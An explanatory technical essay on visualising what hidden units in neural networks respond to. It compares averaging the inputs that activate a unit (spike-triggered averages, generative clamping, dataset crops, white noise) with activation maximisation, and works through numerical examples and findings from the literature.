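# Interpreting hidden units by conditional expected inputs and by activation maximisation

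## What does it mean to ask what a hidden unit responds to?

An artificial neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label for what the photograph shows. It works in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer. The numbers between the input and the output are the network's hidden units. What each hidden unit computes is determined by training rather than chosen by a programmer, so it has to be worked out after the network is trained.

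One way to find out what a hidden unit responds to is to make a picture, either by averaging the inputs that switch the unit on or by searching for the input that activates it most strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, applied both methods to deep networks and argued that under some conditions they should give nearly the same result. The results might still differ, because "what does this unit respond to?" is a less precise question than it sounds.

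Physiologists first asked this question about nerve cells. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex. Spots of light and dark had produced no response in such cells. Then, as *The life of the cortical column* recounts, they slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to an edge at a particular angle. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) takes this experiment as the model for the later work on networks, and uses the physiologists' term for such an image, the cell's preferred stimulus. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) points out that the best stimulus is hard to identify when stimuli have many dimensions, and that knowing it may reveal little about how the cell responds to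 other stimuli. Both problems also apply to networks, although researchers can read every weight in a network and repeat every measurement exactly.

### A unit is a function of the input

The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes the standard hidden unit. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum s through a fixed function called the nonlinearity. Two common choices are the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, s), and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Without the nonlinearity, extra layers would add nothing, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear.

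The chapter has a tiny example. A network receives three inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to return the second if the first is 1 and the third otherwise. One hidden unit that does part of the job is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

which equals 1 when the first two inputs are both 1 and equals 0 in every other case. That unit came from a human designer. When the textbook's authors trained the same network from data, one of its two hidden units came out as ReLU(3.62x₁ + 4.01x₂ + 0.228x₃ − 3.84). With some arithmetic one can see that it is large only when the first two inputs are both 1, so it plays much the same role. But this is a network with two hidden units and three inputs, and the chapter is blunt that realistic networks have too many weights for anyone to read them this way.

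In a network of any size, once the weights are frozen after training, every unit in every layer is a function of the input alone. Running the layers in order on an input x gives one number for the unit, called its activation and written a(x). Here, as in Erhan and colleagues' work, a(x) is the sum before the nonlinearity, including the bias. For a sigmoid unit, reading the value after the nonlinearity instead would not change which of two inputs ranks higher, but it could make the difference harder to see. For example, sums of 5 and 10 become 0.993 and 0.99995. A ReLU turns every negative sum into 0, so it also removes the ranking among inputs with negative sums.

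A researcher can also compute the slope, or gradient, of a(x) with respect to the input. For an image of 784 pixels, the gradient is a list of 784 numbers, each giving the rate at which the activation changes as one pixel brightens slightly and the rest stay fixed. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights while holding the data fixed. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) bases its approach on the fact that networks generally have such a gradient with respect to the input, since repeated small steps along it lead to inputs with higher and higher activation.

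### First-layer weights make a picture, and later weights do not

Units in the first hidden layer can be interpreted more simply, by viewing their weights as an image. The textbook chapter trains a network on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, so each hidden unit has 784 weights, one for each pixel. Placing each weight at its pixel's position, with positive weights light and negative ones dark, produces an image called the unit's filter. According to Erhan and colleagues, networks trained on digits tend to have filters shaped like pen strokes, while networks trained on patches of photographs tend to have edge detectors called Gabor filters, which are short bands of light and dark stripes that fade out towards the sides.

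This picture does describe the unit, in an exact sense. A first-layer activation is a(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, b is the bias, and w·x is the sum of products. Its gradient is w, whatever the input. And suppose we compare only inputs of one overall length ρ (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values). The sum w·x is then greatest when x points in the same direction as w, so the best input is

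x* = ρ w / ‖w‖,

the filter itself, rescaled. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) gives the same formula for inputs of length 1, and adds that a nonlinearity that only ever rises leaves the answer standing. For units further up it offers no formula, because the nonlinearities in between get in the way.

If the MNIST network had a second hidden layer, each unit there would have 512 weights, one for each first-layer unit. Those weights could not be viewed as an image, because the first-layer units are not arranged in a grid. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, have the same problem. In the network studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), each first-layer filter covers 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, so it can be shown as a small colour image. The second layer takes in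 96 channels instead of three, so its filters cannot be shown this way. As Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights*, the underlying difficulty is that a weight from one hidden unit to another means little until one knows what both units represent.

A tempting repair is to multiply the weights through, layer by layer, until they refer to pixels again. Sometimes this works well. It fails when the nonlinearity is doing real work, and a two-line example is enough to show how. Take two first-layer ReLU units with opposite filters, w and −w, and no bias, and let a second-layer unit add them up:

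a(x) = ReLU(w·x) + ReLU(−w·x) = |w·x|.

This unit responds equally strongly to the pattern w and to its photographic negative, but multiplying the weights through gives w − w = 0, which displays as a blank grey square. Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in a real image classifier, in units that detect boundaries between finely and coarsely textured regions. Those units respond whichever side the fine texture is on, but the two cases cancel in the multiplied-through weights, so texture appears to have no influence on the units.

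### Which inputs, and how often?

If the weights cannot serve as the picture, we can instead treat a(x) as a black box and study the inputs that make it large. We must then decide which inputs to consider. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible 28 × 28 images with 256 grey levels, and nearly all of them look like television static. The input distribution, p(x), describes how often each input occurs. For a network that reads handwritten digits, p(x) is close to zero on static and concentrated on images that look like digits. An experimenter can also choose p(x) instead of taking it from a dataset, as a physiologist does when showing a cell random flicker.

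Besides the average image, the most useful summary of p(x) is its covariance matrix, Σ. For images with 784 pixels, Σ has 784 rows and 784 columns. The entry for a pair of pixels is positive if they tend to be brighter than usual at the same time, negative if one tends to be brighter than usual when the other is darker, and zero if they have no linear relationship. The diagonal entries are each pixel's variance. In photographs, the entries for neighbouring pixels are strongly positive because most surfaces cover more than one pixel.

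We can treat the unit as either on (h = 1) or off (h = 0), for example by calling it on whenever a(x) exceeds some threshold. In a deep belief network, one of the two kinds of network in the 2009 work, the units are on or off by design, and the sigmoid of the activation gives the probability of being on (only approximately above the first hidden layer). Two conditional probabilities are easy to confuse here. The probability p(h=1 | x) is how likely the unit is to be on for a given input x, while p(x | h=1) is how often x occurs among all the occasions when the unit is on. Bayes' rule relates the two, and the relation depends on p(x).

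### Mean, mode and strongest input

An everyday example shows how much the answers can differ. The input is the day's rainfall, and the "unit" is on when a commuter carries an umbrella. Here are invented data for 1,000 days.

| Rainfall | Days | Chance of umbrella | Umbrella days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| 2 mm | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| 10 mm | 90 | 90% | 81 |
| 40 mm | 10 | 100% | 10 |

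The question "What weather does the umbrella respond to?" has three correct answers, depending on what "respond to" means. The average rainfall x over the 261 umbrella days (h=1) is 5.4 mm, the mean E[x | h=1], although no single day had exactly that amount. The most common rainfall on umbrella days is 2 mm, the mode of p(x | h=1). An umbrella is most likely at 40 mm, the x that maximises p(h=1 | x), although only 10 of the umbrella days had that rainfall.

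Now suppose the commuter moves to a drier town but keeps the same habits. Of 1,000 days there, 930 are dry, 50 have 2 mm of rain and 20 have 10 mm. The mean rainfall on umbrella days drops to 1.7 mm. The mode becomes 0 mm, since 93 of the 136 umbrella days are now dry. The third answer is still 40 mm, although none of the 1,000 days had that much rain.

The two methods for picturing a hidden unit differ in whether they depend directly on the input distribution p(x). Averaging the inputs that switch the unit on estimates their mean, which depends on p(x). Activation maximisation searches for the input that maximises a(x), and p(x) affects that function only through its influence on the weights during training. For example, the textbook's unit h₁ has zero weight on x₃. If x₃ is a coin flip, the mean of the inputs that switch h₁ on is (1, 1, 0.5). If x₃ always copies x₁ in the data, so that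 their entry in Σ is positive, the mean is (1, 1, 1), and x₃ looks as important as x₁ and x₂. In both cases, the activation is highest when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, regardless of x₃.

A linear unit's activation, w·x + b, has no maximum if the input is unbounded, since doubling an image's contrast doubles w·x. Erhan and colleagues therefore fixed the length of the input at the average length of the examples in the dataset, so p(x) affects their search only through that one number. Later statements of the problem, such as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), often leave out the bound.

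Whether a picture of what a unit responds to should be independent of p(x) depends on the picture's purpose. Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit that is highly active on a photograph of a bird on a branch. One cannot tell from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch is responsible. If birds in the data usually sit on branches, an average over many such photographs has the same problem. Olah and colleagues favour activation maximisation because it can separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. But they also report that an unconstrained search ends in high-frequency noise, which strongly activates the unit and resembles nothing the network would meet in use.

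## How is a unit's conditional expected input computed?

A conditional expected input is a weighted average, so computing one requires a set of inputs and a rule for weighting them. Researchers have drawn the inputs from generative models, datasets of real images, and random noise. The calculation is nearly the same for each source, but the choice matters because the average depends on the input distribution p(x).

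### The formula, and the mean to subtract

For a unit that is either on or off,

E[x | h=1] = Σₓ x p(x | h=1) = Σₓ x p(x) p(h=1 | x) / p(h=1),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs and the second step is Bayes' rule. In the last form, each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs, multiplied by the ratio of the unit's chance of being on for that input to its overall chance of being on. Hong, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall, in *Single neuron computation*, write the average stimulus of a nerve cell in the same way.

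Nobody evaluates that sum directly. In practice one draws N inputs from p(x), runs them through the network, and averages the n inputs that switched the unit on:

m = (1/n) Σ xᵢ, over the inputs with hᵢ = 1.

A graded unit has no natural "on". Either the experimenter picks a threshold, or every input counts in proportion to the response it causes:

m = Σ rᵢ xᵢ / Σ rᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the unit's value after the nonlinearity. The value before the nonlinearity makes a poor weight because it can be negative, so the weights might sum to nearly zero. If every rᵢ is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the one for on/off units.

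For a nerve cell, rᵢ is a number of spikes, the electrical pulses with which the cell signals, and m is the spike-triggered average. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) defines this average as the sum of the stimuli that came just before each spike, divided by the number of spikes. A stimulus followed by two spikes therefore counts twice.

Taken alone, m can mislead, because it contains the average of all the inputs along with whatever is special about those that activate the unit. In the umbrella example, the mean rainfall over all 1,000 days is 1.7 mm. A commuter who tossed a coin each morning would also end up with an average of about 1.7 mm on umbrella days, although rain has no influence on the coin. Similarly, a unit that ignores its input would produce, on MNIST, the average of all the digits. That average is a bright smudge in the middle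 of the image, and it would be easy to mistake for a preference for round shapes. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, accordingly treat the spike-triggered average as a difference between two means, one over the stimuli that caused spikes and one over all the stimuli. With x̄ for the mean input and r̄ for the mean response, a little algebra gives

m − x̄ = (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / r̄.

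This difference is the covariance between the response and each pixel, divided by the mean response. For a pixel with no linear relationship to the response, it is zero, apart from sampling error. For the commuter who looks at the weather, it is 5.4 − 1.7 = 3.7 mm.

Samples of zero-mean noise still have a mean slightly different from zero. The tutorial *Reverse correlation* (2020) recommends pairing every noise image with its negative, which makes the sample mean exactly zero. If r(x) is the unit's response to image x, each pair adds (r(x) − r(−x)) x to the weighted sum, so any constant part of the response cancels.

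### Clamping a unit in a generative model

Erhan and colleagues took their inputs from the network under study. A deep belief network is a generative model, meaning that it can produce new images resembling its training data. Its building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has two layers of on/off units. Every unit has a connection to every unit in the other layer and none to the units in its own. Given the states v of one layer, unit i in the other layer is on with probability

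p(hᵢ=1 | v) = sigmoid(bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ vⱼ),

independently of the units beside it. The same weights serve in the opposite direction.

This independence makes it easy to draw examples by Gibbs sampling, which alternates between sampling the upper layer given the lower and the lower given the upper. After enough rounds, states appear with their probabilities under the model, regardless of the starting point.

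To build a deep belief network, one trains a restricted Boltzmann machine on images, freezes its weights, and trains another machine on the first one's hidden states. Repeating this adds further layers. In the finished network, only the connections between the top two layers still run in both directions, and those below run down towards the image.

To picture unit i in layer j, the procedure is:

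1. Keep only the first j layers, so that layers j − 1 and j are the top pair, and start them in a random state.
2. Fix ("clamp") unit i at 1 and leave every other unit free. Run Gibbs sampling between the two layers.
3. Every 100 rounds, take the current state of layer j − 1 and sample downwards, layer by layer, until an image comes out.
4. Average the images.

The images are samples from the model's p(x | h=1), so their unweighted average estimates E[x | h=1]. Geoffrey Hinton's group had earlier clamped a network's label in the same way to generate digits of a chosen class. Erhan and colleagues see it as an advantage that the number of samples is essentially the only thing to tune.

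They clamped units in the second hidden layer of two networks, one trained on small patches of photographs and the other on MNIST digits. In the first network, each unit's samples all showed roughly the same pattern. Units in the MNIST network had one or two typical patterns each, so the average looked like a digit or like two digits laid over each other. The samples also resembled training examples more than activation maximisation's results did. Some of the resemblance between averages and digits may come from the overall mean, since their definition of E[x | h=1] doesn't subtract it.

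The procedure depends on the Gibbs chain mixing well, which means moving freely among all the kinds of image that occur when the unit is on. Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that it often doesn't. Each round changes the state only a little, so a chain that reaches one kind of image tends to stay there. Suppose that when a unit is on, the image is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, and the chain has a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of switching between them. A run of 10,000 rounds yields 100 images but only about ten switches. The share of 3s among the images will then typically miss the true 50% by 16 percentage points, about as much as if there had been only ten independent images. If the chance of switching is 1 in 100,000, about nine in ten runs never switch. The average then shows a clean 3 or a clean 8, with no sign of the other digit. Running several chains from different starting points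 is a partial check.

Clamping also requires a network that can generate samples. The second kind of network in the 2009 work, a stack of denoising autoencoders (networks trained to restore corrupted images), has no procedure for this. Erhan and colleagues also could not sample from a deep belief network after fine-tuning it to classify, so for MNIST they used networks with only unsupervised training. The sampled inputs follow the model's own p(x), so if the model has learned the data badly, the average includes images that seldom occur.

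### Averaging crops from a dataset

With a dataset of images, one can compute a unit's conditional expected input in any network by running the images through the network and averaging those that activate the unit. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, call their version of this average the Neuron Feature. They applied it to VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories.

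A convolutional unit's filter slides across the image, and at each position the unit receives input from only a small window. In VGG-M, this window is 7 × 7 pixels for the first layer and 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels a side for the next four. The pattern that activates the unit can therefore be anywhere in the photograph, so averaging whole photographs could blend a dog's face in one with a patch of lawn in another. Cropping each photograph to the window that produced the strong activation puts the pattern in about the same place in every crop.

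Misalignment blurs the average. If 100 crops all contain a bright vertical line one pixel wide in the same column, the average keeps the line at full brightness, but if the line's position varies evenly over ten columns, the average has a band ten pixels wide at a tenth of the brightness. Misalignment affects stripes more, because light stripes overlap dark ones and cancel. Cropping corrects only for position, so the average is still blurred if the crops differ in other ways, as it is for a number of VGG-M's units.

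The Neuron Feature is

NF = (1/N_max) Σⱼ wⱼ Iⱼ, with wⱼ = aⱼ / a_max,

where Iⱼ is a crop, aⱼ is the unit's activation on it and a_max is the unit's highest activation on any image. (For a ReLU unit, positive activations are the same before and after the nonlinearity.) A crop qualifies if its activation exceeds 70% of the maximum, and N_max, the largest number of crops, is 100. Rafegas and colleagues chose this double rule after plotting each unit's activations in order of rank. Some units respond almost as strongly to the 400th image as to the first, and for them the cap of 100 decides. For others the activation drops steeply after a few images, and the 70% floor keeps the weak ones out.

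Every weight lies between 0.7 and 1, so the top crop counts at most 1.43 times as much as the last one, and the picture depends mainly on which crops are included. The limit of 100 crops from a collection of 1.2 million photographs amounts to fewer than one crop per ten thousand photographs. A Neuron Feature is therefore a conditional expected input only if "on" means "close to the strongest response in the whole dataset", and for many units it leaves out most of the images that activate them moderately. The formula also does not subtract the overall mean, but this probably makes little difference here because the average of many unrelated crops is close to a featureless patch.

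### Averaging noise

Physiologists usually compute spike-triggered averages from noise, which has a mathematical advantage. Suppose a cell's mean response depends on the stimulus only through one weighted sum, so that r(x) = f(w·x) for some weights w and nonlinearity f. Suppose also that the noise is radially symmetric, meaning that all stimuli of the same length are equally likely. Gaussian noise with independent pixels of equal variance has this property. Chichilnisky proves that the spike-triggered average is then proportional to w.

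The proof pairs each stimulus x with its reflection x* across the line through w. The two have the same length, so they are equally likely, and they have the same product with w, so they cause the same mean response. Their sum points along w. The whole average consists of such pairs, so it points along w too. The shape of f hardly matters, except that f must not be symmetric. For the unit |w·x| in the earlier example, each x and its negative cancel, so the noise average is blank, as the multiplied-through weights were.

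One can then measure the nonlinearity by multiplying each stimulus by the average from the first step, grouping the stimuli by the result, and plotting the mean response in each group. Chichilnisky tested this two-step model on cells from monkey retinas. For one cell, its predictions of the spike counts in a new trial had a typical error of 0.384 spikes per time bin. This was almost as accurate as averaging the cell's own responses to nine earlier runs of the same stimulus, which gave an error of 0.382. For a second cell, the errors were 0.499 for the model and 0.465 for the average of earlier runs.

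Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the method to artificial networks. They trained a small convolutional network to 99.2% test accuracy on MNIST. Then they fed it 1 million 28 × 28 images of white noise, grouped the images by the digit the network assigned, and averaged each group. These averages describe the network's ten outputs rather than hidden units, but the calculation is the same, with h = 1 when the network chose the class in question.

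The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. To measure how much information the averages carried, Borji and Lin used them as templates. They multiplied each test digit pixel by pixel with each of the ten averages, summed the products, and picked the class with the largest total. This classified 25.8% of the test digits correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below 99.2%.

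Borji and Lin repeated the exercise with logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each class. Its noise averages did not look like digits, yet as templates they reached 47.6% accuracy. Its actual weights reached 83.8%, so averaging lost a good deal of information even for a classifier with no hidden layers. Borji and Lin suggest that the digit-like averages of the convolutional network may mean that such networks extract features as human vision does. The evidence for this seems weak. The logistic regression averages worked nearly twice as well as the convolutional network's despite not resembling digits, so how recognisable an average is to a person is a poor measure of what it has captured.

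Networks also divide noise images very unevenly among their units. One MNIST classifier labelled most of the noise images as 8s, and two others that Borji and Lin tried never labelled any as a 1, so they had nothing to average for that class. ImageNet classifiers had the same problem on a larger scale when given 1 million synthetic images at a reduced size of 32 × 32 pixels. ResNet152, a 152-layer network, assigned no images to 564 of its 1,000 classes, and two smaller networks put every image into a single class.

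One response is to make the noise look more like the data. Borji and Lin described the MNIST training images as combinations of 960 Gabor patterns, found the 250 main ways these combinations vary, and generated random images from them. With 1 million such images, the template accuracy rose to 35.5%. With images from a barely trained generative model, about 100 were enough for recognisable digits to appear. But inputs built from pieces of digits will tend to average to something digit-like, so part of what such a picture contains comes from p(x). On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, structured noise did slightly worse than white noise, at 21.67% against 23.71%, and the averages did not resemble the classes with either kind of noise. Borji and Lin think this may be partly because objects in CIFAR-10 are less well aligned than MNIST digits. Consistent with this, the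 averages of the real training images, used as templates, reach 63.1% on MNIST but only 28.69% on CIFAR-10.

### Do noise averages recover the trained filters?

Borji and Lin also computed noise averages for individual units inside the networks, again from 1 million random patterns. In the CIFAR-10 network, they replaced the ReLUs in the convolutional layers with tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, because some ReLU filters were dead. They report that, on both datasets, the averages are "exactly the same" as the trained weights.

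They show trained weights for comparison only for the first layer, where the agreement follows from the mirror argument. A first-layer unit computes f(w·x + b), a function of one weighted sum, so with Gaussian noise its average must be proportional to w. The word "exactly" is too strong, because the average doesn't determine the scale of w and always contains some sampling error. But if a 5 × 5 filter has evenly spread weights and its unit is on for half of 1 million patterns, the error in each pixel is below 1% of the signal, too small to see in a picture.

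The theorem does not hold in general for other kinds of noise, such as pixels that are either black or white. Chichilnisky notes that proportionality still holds for units that are exactly linear or half-wave rectified (in a network, a ReLU without a bias). A tanh unit is neither, but a sum over 25 or more random pixels of similar weight is close to Gaussian, so the departure from proportionality should be small in the first layer.

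The claim that a unit's noise average equals its weights has little meaning above the first layer. The MNIST network has 20 filters in its first layer, so the weights of a second-layer unit form 20 grids of 5 × 5, one for each filter. The unit's noise average is a single image of 14 × 14 pixels, so the two cannot be equal. The first-layer comparison is no evidence that the deeper averages are accurate.

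What a noise average does measure in a deeper unit is a kind of slope. For Gaussian noise with mean μ and variance σ² in every pixel,

(1/σ²) E[(x − μ) r(x)] = the gradient, with respect to μ, of the mean response.

The response-weighted average gives the direction in which shifting the whole noise distribution raises the unit's mean response fastest. *Reverse correlation* calls this a smoothed derivative and emphasises that it depends on the distribution's centre and width, both of which the experimenter chooses.

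The width of the noise can greatly change the result. Suppose a unit has two inputs and the response x₁ + x₂³. With noise of width σ centred on zero, the formula gives the slope (1, 3σ²). For σ = 0.1 that is (1, 0.03), and the second input appears to have almost no effect. For σ = 1 it is (1, 3), and the second input appears three times as important as the first. Both results are correct for the noise used. *Reverse correlation* makes the same point about nerve cells. A cell whose average changes between noise and natural scenes need not have adapted to the scenes, because the average would change for any nonlinear unit.

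### How many images are enough?

For example, suppose the inputs are 28 × 28 noise images whose pixels are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit's weight vector w has norm 1, and its 784 weights have equal magnitude, so each has magnitude 1/28, or about 0.0357. The unit is on when w·x > 0, where x is the input image.

Across all the noise images, w·x has a standard normal distribution. Across those that switch the unit on, its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.798, and the noise perpendicular to w still averages to zero. The expected average is therefore 0.798w, which gives a signal of 0.798 × 0.0357 ≈ 0.0285 in each pixel. With N selected images, the sampling error in each pixel is about 1/√N. For the signal to be five times the error, N must be (5/0.0285)², or about 31,000. The unit is on half the time, so this takes about 62,000 noise images in all. The average then points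 within about 11 degrees of the true filter.

Raising the threshold strengthens the signal in the selected images but also throws more images away. These are the figures for the same unit and the same ratio of 5, with the threshold in standard deviations of w·x:

| Threshold | Share of noise selected | Signal per pixel | Selected images needed | Noise images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0285 | 31,000 | 62,000 |
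| 1 | 16% | 0.054 | 8,400 | 53,000 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.085 | 3,500 | 153,000 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.117 | 1,800 | 1,350,000 |

A moderate threshold doesn't increase the total number of images needed, but a high one increases it greatly. Subtracting the sample mean reduces the total, even though the true mean is zero. With the threshold at 0, it cuts the total from 62,000 to about 31,000, because the images that leave the unit off now contribute with the opposite sign. Weighting each image by the ReLU's output, instead of only by whether the unit is on or off, lowers the total further, to about 27,000.

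Paninski derives the general rule for Gaussian noise in *Convergence Properties of some Spike-Triggered Analysis Techniques*. The error falls as one over the square root of the number of samples. It grows with the number of input dimensions and shrinks as the average shift of the selected inputs along the filter increases. In the worked case, the number of images needed is proportional to the number of pixels the weights cover. A 5 × 5 filter needs about 1,000 selected images. A unit with weights spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, the usual size for ImageNet networks, would need about 5.9 million.

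The precision of the average depends on how many images the unit selects, which can be far fewer than the experimenter generates. In one of Borji and Lin's runs, on pictures of clothing, 484,047 of 1 million structured noise images fell into one class and just 3 into another, too few for a useful average. The Neuron Feature can use only 100 crops because they are so different from noise. Averaging 100 inputs leaves an error of about a tenth of a pixel's usual variation, which would hide a signal of 0.0285 but has little effect on an edge that is present in every crop.

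Researchers still use noise averages to map a network's units quickly. In *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, Klavinskis-Whiting, Fristed and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 2,592 ReLU units to predict the next frame of wildlife films, in patches of 36 × 36 pixels. To test whether its units connect to one another as cells in the mouse visual cortex do, they needed each unit's location and preferred pattern. They presented 25,000 frames of Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, then averaged the frames for each unit, weighting each frame by the unit's response. Many of the averages looked like Gabor filters, as they do for cells in the visual cortex.

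By the reckoning above, if each frame counts as a separate trial, 25,000 frames are rather few for a unit with weights spread over all 1,296 pixels, because the signal would be only three or four times the error. They are ample for a unit confined to about 100 pixels, where the signal would be more than ten times the error. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues kept only units whose averages had a clear location and shape. They dropped 19% of the units because the field in the average was less than half a pixel in size and 12% because a Gabor filter fitted it poorly. Some units failed both tests, so the total dropped was 30%. More frames would help only if a unit failed because its average was still too noisy. A unit can also fail because it has no compact preferred pattern, or because its responses to a pattern and to the pattern's negative cancel.

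## How does activation maximisation find an input, and what shapes the result?

Activation maximisation averages nothing. It starts with a single input, usually random static, and changes it little by little so that the unit's activation rises. Erhan and colleagues arrived at this idea from top-activating examples. One can search a dataset for the images on which a unit is most active, but one must then decide how many to keep and how to combine them. Nothing requires the search to stay inside the dataset, so they looked for the best input of any kind:

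x* = arg max a(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ.

"Arg max" means the input at which a(x) is largest, and ρ is again the average length of the examples in the dataset.

### The 2009 procedure

The search is a short loop:

1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels.
3. Add a small multiple η of the gradient to x.
4. Rescale x to length ρ.
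5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

The experimenter chooses η by trial and error, although in the 2009 experiments one value worked for all the units in a layer. The loop is only certain to approach an input that no small change improves, and a very different input may activate the unit more. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the loop from nine random inputs for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation.

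The loop doesn't keep pixels between 0 and 1 after the first step, so x* can contain negative brightnesses, which no scanned digit has. Forcing the pixels back into range made the pictures worse. Erhan and colleagues accepted the out-of-range values because they wanted something like a filter, which doesn't have to be a possible digit.

They maximised a, the value before the sigmoid. The value after it, s = sigmoid(a), has the same maximising input, but that input is much harder to find by maximising s. By the chain rule, the gradient of s is s(1 − s) times the gradient of a. If a random start gives a = −10, that factor is about 0.000045 and the input barely moves. With a ReLU in place of the sigmoid, the gradient would be exactly zero wherever a is negative.

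A similar problem arises for a classifier's outputs, which usually pass through a softmax, exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ), to become probabilities. Suppressing the other classes can raise a class's probability without adding any evidence for the class itself. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising the scores before the softmax gives better pictures. But Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" also tends to raise the score for "impala", a similar antelope, which can end up higher. Units in a hidden layer can overlap in the same way. Erhan and colleagues checked for this by feeding each unit's maximising input to the other units in its layer, and found that the patterns were mostly specific to their own units.

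### One step by hand

For a linear unit the gradient is always w, so each step turns x towards w, and rescaling doesn't change the direction. Unless x starts out pointing exactly away from w, the loop therefore approaches the rescaled filter, ρw/‖w‖. (Measuring the input's length in a way that allows for correlated pixels would give a different direction.)

With a second layer the gradient depends on where x is. Consider a unit with two inputs,

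a(x) = sigmoid(4x₁) + 2 sigmoid(x₂),

and let ρ = 1. The first-layer weights are 4 and 1 and the second-layer weights are 1 and 2, so multiplying them through gives 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which makes x₁ look twice as important.

Suppose the search is at x = (0.8, 0.6), where the activation is 2.25. The first sigmoid receives 3.2, where it has nearly levelled off and its slope is only 0.038. The second receives 0.6, where its slope is 0.229. The gradient is

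(1 × 0.038 × 4, 2 × 0.229 × 1) = (0.15, 0.46),

so at this point x₂ matters about three times as much as x₁. With η = 1, the step leads to (0.95, 1.06), which has length 1.42. Dividing by that length gives (0.67, 0.74), and the activation there is 2.29.

Further steps converge near (0.59, 0.81), where the activation is 2.30. There the gradient points in the same direction as x, so a step only lengthens x and the rescaling undoes it. The direction of the multiplied-through weights, (0.89, 0.45), gives a lower activation of 2.19. Erhan and colleagues note that the gradient follows the multiplied-through weights when the first-layer sigmoids are far from levelling off, as they are in this example near x = (0, 0).

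### Why large images turn into noise

The 2009 method worked on 28 × 28 digits and 12 × 12 patches of photographs. On 20 × 20 patches it no longer converged to a single answer, which Erhan and colleagues attributed to the complexity of the inputs. On full-sized photographs there was a worse problem, because the result could be unrecognisable to a person. In an example from the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, maximising a classifier's "bell pepper" output produces fine-grained static that the classifier labels a bell pepper.

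In a large input, tiny changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in activation. Suppose a linear unit has weights of equal magnitude, with ‖w‖ = 1, and the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The activation then also has a standard deviation of 1. If every pixel changes by 0.01, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the activation rises by 0.12 standard deviations in a 12 × 12 patch, which has 144 values. In a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528, it rises by 3.9 standard deviations, although nobody would notice such a small change in each pixel. Real pixels are correlated and real units are not linear, but gradient ascent searches for this kind of change, in which many tiny adjustments all raise the activation. Photographs contain little fine-grained pattern of this sort, so training probably did little to stop the network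 responding to it.

The architecture also contributes. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the pattern to pooling and strided convolutions, in which the filter skips positions as it slides. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls inside two windows and the others fall inside one. Gradients therefore tend to be larger at those pixels, and after many optimisation steps the image develops a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand the rest of the pattern.

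The same search started from a photograph can produce an adversarial example, such as a slightly altered picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich". In both cases the optimiser has succeeded in producing a high activation. The picture is an artefact only relative to the inputs the network normally receives, so later researchers changed the objective to favour some kinds of image over others.

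### Penalties, blur and jitter

The usual way to express such a preference is to subtract a penalty R(x), called a regulariser, and maximise a(x) − R(x). The simplest choice is a norm penalty, R(x) = (λ/2)‖x‖², whose gradient is λx. With a step size of 1, the update becomes

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)xₜ + ∇a(xₜ),

so the image shrinks slightly before each step. The search stops where ∇a = λx, which is the condition the 2009 loop reaches with its fixed length. For a linear unit the answer is w/λ, the same picture at a different contrast. A norm penalty prevents extreme pixel values, but it can't remove a checkerboard, because it treats all images of the same length alike.

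Total variation does distinguish them. In its simplest form, it adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The rows 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 have the same length, but the total variation is 7 for the first and 1 for the second. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. According to *Feature Visualization*, this blurring amounts to a norm penalty that grows with spatial frequency, the fineness of the stripes that make up the image. Both methods also weaken genuine edges. The effect would presumably be worst for a unit that detects fine texture, because the penalty acts on that texture.

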